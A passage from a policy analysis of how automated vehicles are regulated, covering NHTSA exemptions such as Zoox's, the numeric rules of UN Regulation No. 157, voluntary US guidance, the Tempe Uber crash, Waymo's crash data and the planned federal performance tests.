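*Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, counts nearly forty comments, which identified manual control requirements and older brake and lighting provisions. On 3 June 2026 NHTSA also published 14 final rules deleting obsolete text. Updated standards had already replaced that text when NHTSA proposed the rules in May 2025, but even these deletions took about a year to finalize.

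### Exemptions

A maker that does not want to wait for a revision can apply for an exemption. It must satisfy at least one of four legal grounds:

- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing its safety.
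- Complying would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Act. It has to announce the application, take comments and publish its decision. The insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026) reports that exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles per maker per year, and that the agency spent years reviewing several petitions without acting on them.

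The fourth ground is a vague functional rule. It sets a goal of overall safety without specifying how to measure it or how to weigh a strength in one area against a weakness in another. A manufacturer that cannot meet the precise standards therefore has to persuade officials under a much looser standard.

Federal law lets a company deploy any number of fully self-driving vehicles without NHTSA approval if they have the required human controls, as converted ordinary cars do when they keep the steering wheel and pedals. A company that designs a car without those controls has to apply to NHTSA and accept a cap on how many it can deploy. The standards therefore favour the older layout regardless of which car drives better.

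A separate exemption covers research, demonstrations and a few other non-commercial purposes. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA granted it to more than 460 imported vehicles with an automated driving system. Until April 2025, it did not consider American-built vehicles for this exemption because its regulations covered only imports. The agency accepts that this unintentionally gave companies building vehicles abroad more room to innovate.

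### Zoox

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. In July 2022 it claimed to have certified that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated and in December 2024 reported several apparent breaches, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In August 2025 the agency allowed Zoox to run the vehicles for demonstrations, provided the company withdrew its claims of compliance.

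Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA invited comments in March 2026 and granted the exemption at the end of July, just over eleven months after the application. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) describes the exemption as a first for the industry.

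The official notice from NHTSA (2026) exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards on the ground that overall safety is equal. These standards cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two aspects of occupant protection. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 in total.

NHTSA used to attach conditions to exemptions only rarely, and it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. For Zoox it put the operating conditions in a separate authorisation that it can change as the ADS improves or problems emerge. The law firm summary Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the main conditions:

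- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without a companion.
- Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases, and report each month on events such as ADS disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations.
- After a crash or other incident, it must submit data, video and police reports within set periods.
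- NHTSA may change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency identifies an imminent danger.

None of the eight standards concerns remote staff. Zoox must provide them as a condition of the federal exemption it needed for its brakes, lamps and other equipment. A competitor whose robotaxis have all the required equipment needs no exemption and so has no such federal duty, even if its vehicles depend just as much on remote help.

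### Enforcement against the cost of revision

The Zoox case shows one advantage of exact standards. NHTSA could identify apparent breaches by comparing the vehicle with the text, which would have been much harder if the law had only required manufacturers to build a reasonably safe car. But the agency took more than two years to report them, so precise wording did not make enforcement quick.

Exact standards also treat makers equally. Every light vehicle must meet the same stopping distances, and a newcomer can look them up. With exemptions, NHTSA tailors the operating conditions to each company, so two competitors may face different conditions, and neither can be sure what the agency will ask for next. But exemptions also let the agency learn from the exempted fleet. Baker Donelson notes that NHTSA wants the reports from Zoox partly to help it develop a national standard.

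Exactly worded standards take a long time to revise. NHTSA first asked for comments on barriers to automated vehicles in February 2018 and published its proposals on Nos. 102, 103 and 104 eight years later, in March 2026. Revising the crash protection standards took two years from the proposal to the final rule in 2022. Precision cannot be the only reason for these delays, because the change to No. 102 is nine words long, and the agency decided on the Zoox application in under a year once it had made exemptions a priority. Staffing and political attention probably matter as much as the wording.

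The parts of No. 135 that prescribe equipment and the tester's actions became obsolete, but its stopping distances, which are just as exact, need no revision for driverless cars. This supports specifying results precisely and seldom dictating exactly how to achieve them, though a results-based rule can still go out of date if its test procedure relies on a pedal.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* suggests that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the agency has updated the standards. Updating the eight standards in Zoox's exemption will take some time. NHTSA has proposed changes to three (Nos. 103, 104 and 135) and announced plans to update four more (Nos. 108, 111, 201 and 208), but has done neither for No. 205, on glazing. If any of the eight still rules out its current vehicle in July 2028, Zoox will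 need another exemption or a different vehicle.

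## UN Regulation No. 157: detailed rules for automated lane keeping

In June 2020 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping systems. Unlike the American brake standard, which sets exact limits for one part of a car, it sets exact limits for the driving itself. It took effect on 22 January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it, among them the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a paper on test scenarios, describes it as the first binding international rule for Level 3 automation. Its drafters had very little experience of such cars in ordinary use, so the regulation is a good test of whether setting exact limits early does harm.

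### The system and its permitted roads

Once the driver switches it on, an automated lane keeping system steers and controls speed within one lane. The driver can then do something else, if traffic law allows, but must take over when the system signals. The original text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2022) permits the system only in passenger cars and only up to 60 km/h. It also limits use to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated, which in practice means traffic jams on motorways.

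The regulation combines every kind of requirement. Some are vague, such as that the system must be "free of unreasonable risks" and must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Others are precise. At 60 km/h the vehicle must keep a gap of at least 26.7 metres to the vehicle ahead, and its sensors must detect road users at least 46 metres ahead, though the manufacturer can choose between cameras, radar and other sensors. A few clauses prescribe the means, such as the one requiring the instruction to take over to include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The manufacturer must also document its safety reasoning for a technical service, a testing body that works for the approval authority.

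### Handing over to the driver

Under the regulation, a signal telling the driver to take over is called a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must give the signal early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, the system must give the signal as soon as it detects the problem.

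The system keeps driving after the signal, but it must turn off any entertainment on the car's own screens at once and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 metres while stopping.

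The system must also monitor whether the driver can take over. It must have confirmed this from at least two separate signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a manufacturer used these time limits in full, a driver who fell asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or more than 900 metres at 60 km/h, before the car began to stop.

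### The cut-in formula

The most exact requirement covers cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves over from the next lane into the space ahead. Some cut-ins leave so little room that no system could avoid a crash, so the drafters needed a dividing line. They based it on the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The system must avoid the collision whenever

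TTC > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the relative speed of the two vehicles. The first term is often given as relative speed divided by 12 m/s², which is the same thing. The TTC counts from the moment when the other vehicle's nearest front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking.

The formula describes a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. The car needs a distance of *v*²/12 to lose its excess speed, and dividing that distance by *v* gives the first term. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which means a gap of 11.8 metres. The car uses up 3.5 metres of the gap during the delay and 8.3 metres while braking. At this speed, the system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but the formula does not require it to avoid one that cuts in 11 metres ahead.

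| Relative speed | TTC threshold | Gap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.60 s | 24.0 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 2.43 s | 60.8 m |

The duty applies only if the other vehicle also holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measuring point. Even when a cut-in does not meet these conditions, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

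The formula has no term for the road surface. A car cannot brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so a separate, vaguer clause requires the system to adapt its speed to the conditions.

### A simulated careful driver

For situations that the numbers do not cover, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". That is a vague standard, and Annex 3 of the regulation offers guidance on it by simulating such a driver. In a cut-in, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

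1. The other vehicle strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, which is more than normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the annex classes it as preventable, and the system should avoid it too.

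The cut-in formula can require more of the system than this driver could manage. Suppose the relative speed is 10 m/s and the sideways movement becomes visible exactly 0.72 seconds before the measuring point. The driver needs 1.15 seconds before braking, so braking starts at least 0.43 seconds after that point. The driver therefore needs a gap of nearly 14 metres, while the formula requires the system to manage with 11.8. The drafters intended something like this, since they note in the annex that a system may prevent some crashes that a human could not.

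Most of the values came from Japan. The original text attributes the 0.375 metres and the 0.4 seconds to Japanese research and calls the 0.75 seconds "common data in Japan". The build-up of braking should be much the same anywhere, but drivers on a German motorway could well wander more or less within their lane. A later version of the regulation, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), keeps the values but drops the notes on their sources.

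That version also adds a second simulated driver, who anticipates the risk and brakes in proportion to it, gently at first and at no more than 6 m/s². Manufacturers and authorities may take guidance from either driver model, so the same cut-in could count as preventable under one but not the other. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined the annex's three kinds of situation: cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and a vehicle ahead leaving the lane. The effect of the chosen scenario parameters on the outcome depended on the type of situation, the driver model and the criteria used to judge the result.

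*The ConScenD Dataset* explains that the regulation outlines the track tests only in general terms and the technical service picks the specific parameters. Engineers who turned the tests into computer simulations first had to work towards a common reading, because the descriptions were open to interpretation. Two technical services could therefore put the same car through tests of different difficulty, even though both applied the same threshold for cut-ins.

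### From 60 to 130 km/h

The drafters knew that the first limits were provisional. In the introduction to the 2020 text, they called 60 km/h "a first step". They also restricted the rule to passenger cars to finish on time, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The site's list of working papers, *UN Regulation No. 157*, shows that Germany, Japan and the carmakers' association OICA were still submitting papers on the cut-in criteria in January and February 2020. Germany proposed a limit of 130 km/h and automated lane changes on 15 July 2020, three weeks after the regulation was adopted and six months before it took effect.

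| Change | Proposed | Adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries, buses and coaches | September 2020 | November 2021 | 14 months |
| Speeds up to 130 km/h | July 2020 | June 2022 | 23 months |
| Lane changes | July 2020 | June 2022 | 23 months |

The last two changes took effect together on 4 January 2023, nearly 30 months after Germany proposed them. They met little resistance. According to a September 2020 meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS*, delegates from ten countries, including China, France and the United Kingdom, and from the European Commission were "rather supportive". Drafting the text probably took much of the time. GlobalAutoRegs records that, late in the process, a special group was still deciding which lane-change abilities to require above 60 km/h, when a car may swerve across a lane marking, and what data it must record.

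A car that stops in its own lane on a fast motorway is a serious hazard, much more so than in a traffic jam. The amended text therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

The amendment left the cut-in formula unchanged, because the formula depends only on relative speed and works as well at 130 km/h as at 60. The table of following distances still ends at 60 km/h, and above that speed the car must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in. The requirement to avoid a crossing pedestrian also applies only up to 60 km/h. At higher speeds the system must only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The drafters used vaguer wording for part of the new speed range, presumably because they could not yet say what a system should achieve there.

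The lane-change rules are as exact as the cut-in formula. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not force an approaching vehicle to brake at more than 3 m/s². If its sensors detect nothing behind, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A radio message could replace this assumption with a real vehicle's position and speed, but the calculation doesn't allow for one. Detailed rules, like vague ones, can evidently leave out communication.

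Later amendments were smaller. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists one from June 2025, adopted by 37 votes to none, which limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle". GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the United Kingdom and Germany proposed in September 2026 to align the regulation's safety management provisions with those for driver assistance systems.

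The change took thirty months, which is slow given that most delegates favoured it from the start, but still much quicker than NHTSA's work on gear displays.

### Two products and their withdrawal

Germany's vehicle authority granted the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, 11 months after it took effect, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. BMW followed with Personal Pilot in its 7 Series. No other carmaker appears to have put a system on sale under the regulation.

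S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was dropping Personal Pilot from this year's revised 7 Series and that Mercedes was expected to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS. Its reasons were the price of €6,000 to €7,000, limited usefulness and regular deactivation, which disappointed customers. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis shelved its own programme, AutoDrive, in 2025.

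Mercedes describes its withdrawal as temporary. A press report reposted on Slashdot attributes the withdrawal to middling demand and high production costs, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites changes among Mercedes' suppliers.

### Did the numbers help the first approvals?

People who work on approvals thought the regulation helped. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, said in 2020 that it gave manufacturers "reliable guidance" for the major international markets, according to Connected Automated Driving's *TÜV SÜD explains first SAE level 3 UNECE regulation*. Germany's federal highway research institute, BASt, wrote that the first systems now had the international framework they needed for approval. TÜV SÜD has an interest in rules that require testing, but the order of events fits both statements.

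Neither statement shows that the specific numbers mattered, rather than simply having a regulation. Before 2021 the law itself was an obstacle, because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required a human driver to be in charge, as *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* notes. A vaguer regulation might have opened the market just as well. The same UN forum adopted a vaguer regulation for driverless vehicles in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, and that regulation, No. 185, sets no such numbers.

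The better argument for the numbers is that countries applying the regulation generally have to accept each other's approvals. An Italian authority can more easily trust a German approval if it knows that the car avoided a cut-in at 1.18 seconds than if it knows only that a German official found the car's risks reasonable. But the numbers cover only part of an approval. Drive Pilot also had to pass an audit of its safety documents, in which the technical service judged the maker's reasoning.

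### Did they confine the product?

From the first approval until January 2023, the regulation confined Drive Pilot to slow traffic. A system that costs thousands of euros and works only in motorway jams will appeal mainly to people who are often stuck in them. The restriction came from the speed cap, not from the cut-in formula or the simulated driver. The cap limits where and when a car may use the system but does not regulate how well the system must drive. In that respect, it is more like Michigan's early ban on automated vehicles outside testing than a performance test.

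The cap explains much less after January 2023. The law then allowed 130 km/h, but Drive Pilot reached only 95 km/h in Germany, according to S&P Global, and was still expected to disappear. The American version supports the same conclusion, but only weakly at best. Drive Pilot went on sale in the United States in late 2023, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. It worked only up to 40 mph (64 km/h) there, even though Regulation No. 157 does not apply, but Mercedes may have carried over a design made for the UN limit.

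The regulation may also account for part of the cost. A system that exceeds 60 km/h needs sensors with enough rear range for a safe lane change, and every system needs driver monitoring and a data recorder. But a careful maker would probably fit much of this equipment anyway before letting drivers look away at 130 km/h. With only two products, both from German luxury brands, nobody can separate these effects with much confidence. On the evidence so far, cost and weak demand explain the withdrawals better than the cap does, though the cap probably made the product less attractive in its first year.

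For now, Mercedes is offering American buyers of the revised S-Class an advanced driver-assistance system that they have to supervise. Its representatives told WardsAuto that the company is also developing a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the limit that the regulation has allowed since 2023. If that system reaches the market, its sales will show whether buyers objected to the low speed or to the price.

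## Voluntary federal guidance in the United States, 2016 to 2026

The US federal government gave voluntary guidance to the makers of every kind of ADS, whereas the United Nations forum wrote speeds, distances and delays into law for one kind of system. The US vehicle standards for brakes, lamps and crash protection still applied, and NHTSA could still order recalls of defective vehicles. But no federal standard has yet covered how well an ADS drives.

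The Department of Transportation (DOT), of which NHTSA is part, issued its first policy in September 2016. It asked developers to complete a 15-point "Safety Assessment" and offered the states a model policy, according to U.S. DOT's *Automated Vehicles*. A year later NHTSA replaced this policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which cut the 15 points to 12 by dropping privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, approved of the change in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, arguing that registration is a matter for the states and that nobody agrees on an ethical framework for these systems.

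In 2017, NHTSA made the usual case for loose rules. It said the technology was changing fast and it knew of no single standard for judging a developer's methods, so "each entity is free to be creative and innovative". NHTSA also said developers did not need to wait before testing or selling their systems.

### The twelve safety elements

| Element | What NHTSA suggests |
|---|---|
| System safety | Follow a recognised engineering process, analyse hazards and plan for malfunctions |
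| Operational design domain | Document the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the ADS works |
| Object and event detection and response | Detect and respond to other road users, animals, emergency vehicles and roadworks |
| Fallback | Reach a low-risk state after a failure, such as a stop outside the traffic lanes |
| Validation methods | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests |
| Human-machine interface | Show people in and around the vehicle what the ADS is doing |
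| Cybersecurity | Design against attacks and share news of weaknesses |
| Crashworthiness | Protect occupants, including those in unusual seating layouts |
| Behaviour after a crash | Make the vehicle safe, for example by cutting the power |
| Data recording | Store enough data to reconstruct a crash |
| Consumer education | Teach buyers and staff what the system can and cannot do |
| Laws | Obey traffic law and keep up with changes to it |

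NHTSA's guidance is worded very generally. On validation, for example, "entities are encouraged to develop validation methods to appropriately mitigate the safety risks". A developer that runs a thousand track tests and one that runs ten could both say they had done this. Under several elements, NHTSA suggests only "a documented process" for assessment, testing and validation. This resembles a process requirement but is not binding, because the guidance is "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism".

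A few passages are more definite. An ADS should be able to indicate five states to its operator or occupant, including that it is working properly, has a fault, or is requesting a handover of control. After a crash, the data should show whether the ADS or a person was driving. A binding rule could have included both of these modest recommendations in 2017 without favouring any sensor or layout.

None of the twelve elements is about V2X, and neither were the three that NHTSA dropped. The nearest reference says that a vehicle that has crashed should share relevant data to reduce the harm, if it has "vehicle communications technology" or a link to an operations centre. NHTSA also lists communication failure as one of the things designers should consider. If a driverless vehicle has a remote dispatcher, the dispatcher should be able to know the state of the ADS at all times. NHTSA does not suggest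 how reliable the link to the dispatcher should be or how long a vehicle may drive without it.

### Safety self-assessments

NHTSA encouraged each developer to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, a summary of how it had addressed the twelve elements. For each element, the developer was to state either that it had considered the element during development or that the element did not apply. The agency wanted concise documents without confidential business information, and did not review or approve them. It also published the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, which uses crashworthiness as its worked example.

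NHTSA knew of 26 assessments by 28 December 2020, all available online (NHTSA, 2021). Their publishers included Waymo, General Motors, Ford, Uber and the delivery company Nuro. NHTSA later cut the number of assessments it expected from 20 to 4, at about 600 hours of work each, in a paperwork filing with the same title as the guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (NHTSA, 2025).

The assessments described where a company planned to operate, what sensors it used, and how it said it trained its test drivers. This was somewhat useful to state officials who otherwise knew only what the press reported. But a company could follow all of NHTSA's advice without disclosing any failure rates, and companies did not have to measure anything in the same way. The assessments therefore could not show which system was safer, or whether any of them was safe enough.

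NHTSA meant the assessments partly for the states, yet it "strongly" urged the states not to turn the guidance into law. Its motive was reasonable, since fifty versions of the same twelve elements would have burdened developers. But the federal government was not making the guidance binding either, so the states could do so only by ignoring part of NHTSA's advice.

### Later documents and V2X

DOT then published three more policy documents. U.S. DOT's *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018) dealt with V2X more directly than the 2017 guidance because the department wanted to keep the 5.9 GHz radio band available for road safety. It did not ask manufacturers to use the band. U.S. DOT (2020) set out ten principles for the whole federal government, and U.S. DOT (2021) set out a comprehensive plan. All three were policy statements, so they could not require manufacturers to install V2X radios.

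They also left the technical advice unchanged. The 2018 document built on the 2017 guidance but did not replace it, according to NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Releases 'Preparing for the Future of Transportation'*. In 2017 the agency had planned to update the twelve elements regularly as it learned more, but it did not begin to replace them until July 2026. Over roughly the same period, the UN forum adopted Regulation No. 157, more than doubled the regulation's speed limit and extended it to cover lane changes. An agency can revise guidance without most of the formal steps that a regulation needs, but it still has to assign people to do the work, and no one violates a requirement if the old text stays in place.

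### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, six months after NHTSA issued the guidance, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own ADS, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reported its findings in November 2019.

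The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The system identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms.

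At 44 mph (71 km/h), a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it needs less than 40 metres to stop. The sensors had detected enough in time, and the failure was in how the software used the information.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and found that Arizona had not overseen the testing adequately. It recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that the agency then judge whether the safeguards were adequate. NHTSA did not make the assessments compulsory, and *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, from the 2025 renewal, still describes them as voluntary disclosure.

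The 2017 guidance had covered nearly everything that went wrong in Uber's March 2018 crash. It advised developers to analyse hazards, to detect pedestrians, and to consider monitoring whether a human driver was paying attention. Uber could disregard all of it without breaking a federal rule. Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

A compulsory assessment would not have helped much on its own, because Uber could truthfully have written that it had considered pedestrians. The NTSB also recommended that a qualified person review the assessment and be able to object, which matters more. A performance test might have worked better still. A test with a dummy crossing a track at night, away from any marked crosswalk, would probably have exposed the fault in an afternoon, if the rule covered prototypes as well as vehicles on sale.

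### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021, NHTSA issued its first binding measure aimed specifically at these systems, an order requiring manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system within set time limits. NHTSA explains that it had previously learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them.

The order specifies which crashes companies must report and how soon, but it does not restrict vehicle design. Supporters of loose rules can include this kind of duty from the start, but here it came almost five years after the first policy. In April 2025 NHTSA narrowed the order so that companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have nothing to report, and multiple companies no longer have to report the same crash. The agency is now drafting a regulation to make the reporting permanent.

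The reports are useful for finding individual faults but not for ranking systems by safety. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, companies reported 787 alleged crashes involving Level 2 systems and 517 involving an ADS. Level 2 systems are much more common, so these totals do not show which technology is safer. A comparison would require the number of miles each had driven under similar conditions.

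### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage, which its researchers have used to compare its cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers Waymo's driving with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA's order requires, and the human crash rate from police records for the same areas, restricted to ordinary streets and weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most.

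Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which made up the largest part of the difference. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, although that figure is based on only a handful of crashes.

These differences are large, and errors in the method seem unlikely to explain all of them. However, the researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison leaves out motorways. People do not report every minor crash to the police, so the human rate for slight injuries depends partly on an estimate of the missing ones. The comparison also covers too few miles to settle the question of deaths. The American rate is roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so even average human driving would produce less than one death in 56.7 million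 miles. Waymo has driven many more miles since then, which should narrow the uncertainty.

This is the best available evidence for voluntary guidance, since a company operating without a federal driving standard appears to have become considerably safer than the drivers around it. But it is the record of one careful and well-funded company, and Uber operated under the same guidance. Waymo also had to consider its reputation, its legal liability and some states' permit conditions, and the data cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the guidance.

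### Driverless cars and emergency crews

A crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no collision. On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026) reports that the agency had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking crews, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the warning that a vehicle that cannot safely deal with these crews "is a danger to the general public".

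If a robotaxi delays an ambulance for three minutes without touching it, someone may die as a result, but the delay would not appear in Waymo's comparison. The letter cites multiple instances but gives no rate, so it does not show whether robotaxis obstruct crews more often than human drivers do. Morrison's point was partly that crews can at least tell a human driver to move. In an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said that crews do not bring spare people to drive a robotaxi away.

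In 2017 NHTSA wrote that an ADS should handle emergency vehicles, police directing traffic and temporary roadworks. Nine years later it was calling developers to meetings about the first two, and Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. The guidance had identified the right hazards but gave developers and the agency no test for whether a system could handle them.

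### The chapters proposed in 2026

On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a public docket for guidance to replace the 2017 document. It will release drafts one chapter at a time and combine them once it has read the comments, as NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* sets out. Comments close on 31 July 2027 at the earliest, so the finished text will probably appear about ten years after the one it replaces. GlobalAutoRegs lists the 15 possible chapters that NHTSA presented to a UN working group in October. Arranged by subject, they are:

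- **Driving:** system capabilities and behavioural competencies; work zones; interactions with emergency responders; adherence to the laws of several jurisdictions.
- **Evidence of safety:** safety cases; safety management systems; verification and validation with advanced testing methods; considerations for driverless deployment.
- **Vehicle and passengers:** crashworthiness; behaviour after a crash; human-machine interface; accessible design.
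- **Operation:** remote assistance and operational oversight; data monitoring, capture, reporting and governance; maintenance, fleet operations, continuous monitoring and later enhancement.

Federal guidance used to cover remote assistance in a sentence about dispatchers. It gives the subject its own chapter now that companies run driverless fleets with staff in remote centres. At a NHTSA meeting in March 2026, participants discussed how remote assistance differs from remote driving, how to train remote staff and what connectivity to require, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

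V2X does not appear in any chapter title, but it could come up under work zones or emergency responders, because a road crew or a fire engine could warn approaching vehicles by radio. Cybersecurity, which was a separate element in 2017, has no chapter of its own. The titles are only possibilities, and NHTSA may add to them during the year of comments.

### From advice to tests

NHTSA first asked the public about a safety framework for the ADS itself in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). It acknowledged that its regulatory notices had dealt more with vehicle design than with ADS performance, and defended this as appropriate for the time. More than five years later, on 10 March 2026, it announced the start of work on binding performance requirements, and it expects this work to result in one or more federal vehicle standards.

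The planned tests would assess "behavioural competencies", things a competent driver can do. According to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, NHTSA will also choose measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. Morrison hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029.

That date is ambitious. The agenda scheduled the first step, an advance notice asking for comments, for October 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published it by early December. The agency must then propose a rule, take comments again and issue a final version. Taking comments and issuing the final version took it two years for crash protection, a subject on which it had decades of experience.

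The tests will be difficult to write, partly because the right set depends on each vehicle's ODD, and partly because a developer can tune its software to any fixed test. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew up an early list of minimum competencies, which NHTSA cited in 2017 along with their warning that these were "necessary, but by no means sufficient". A vehicle that passes a test for stopping at a school bus may still be unsafe elsewhere, though failing it would clearly show that the vehicle is not ready. Tests of this kind would catch faults like Uber's, which general advice had not caught.

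The agenda classifies the planned rule as deregulatory, even though it would be the first federal standard on how an ADS drives. The probable reason is that NHTSA hopes one national test will replace what the agenda calls a patchwork of state laws.

### The national strategy

DOT published *America Leads* (2026), its strategy for 2026 to 2030, on 3 September. Its four goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and corridors on which vehicles can cross state lines easily. DOT's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the strategy creates no new duties. The strategy lists rules that DOT's agencies are already preparing, along with easier exemptions and the new guidance.

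The strategy is clearer on V2X than its predecessors. Automated vehicles must be able to drive safely on existing roads, and DOT will not require V2X or smart infrastructure for deployment. DOT also does not expect road owners to invest specially for these vehicles in the foreseeable future.

DOT is still interested in communication. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the department wants states and companies to agree on common data formats and protocols so that vehicles can receive information about road closures, work zones and lane shifts. DOT is also offering up to $5 million for prototypes that combine connectivity with automation, according to its *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*.

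The position on deployment is sensible, because a car that needed a signal from every other car would be useless while most cars cannot send one. But this reasoning covers only vehicles that can operate without messages, so it does not settle what to require of a vehicle whose maker has chosen to rely on them, or of a robotaxi that needs its remote staff to get moving again.

### Industry, cities and safety groups

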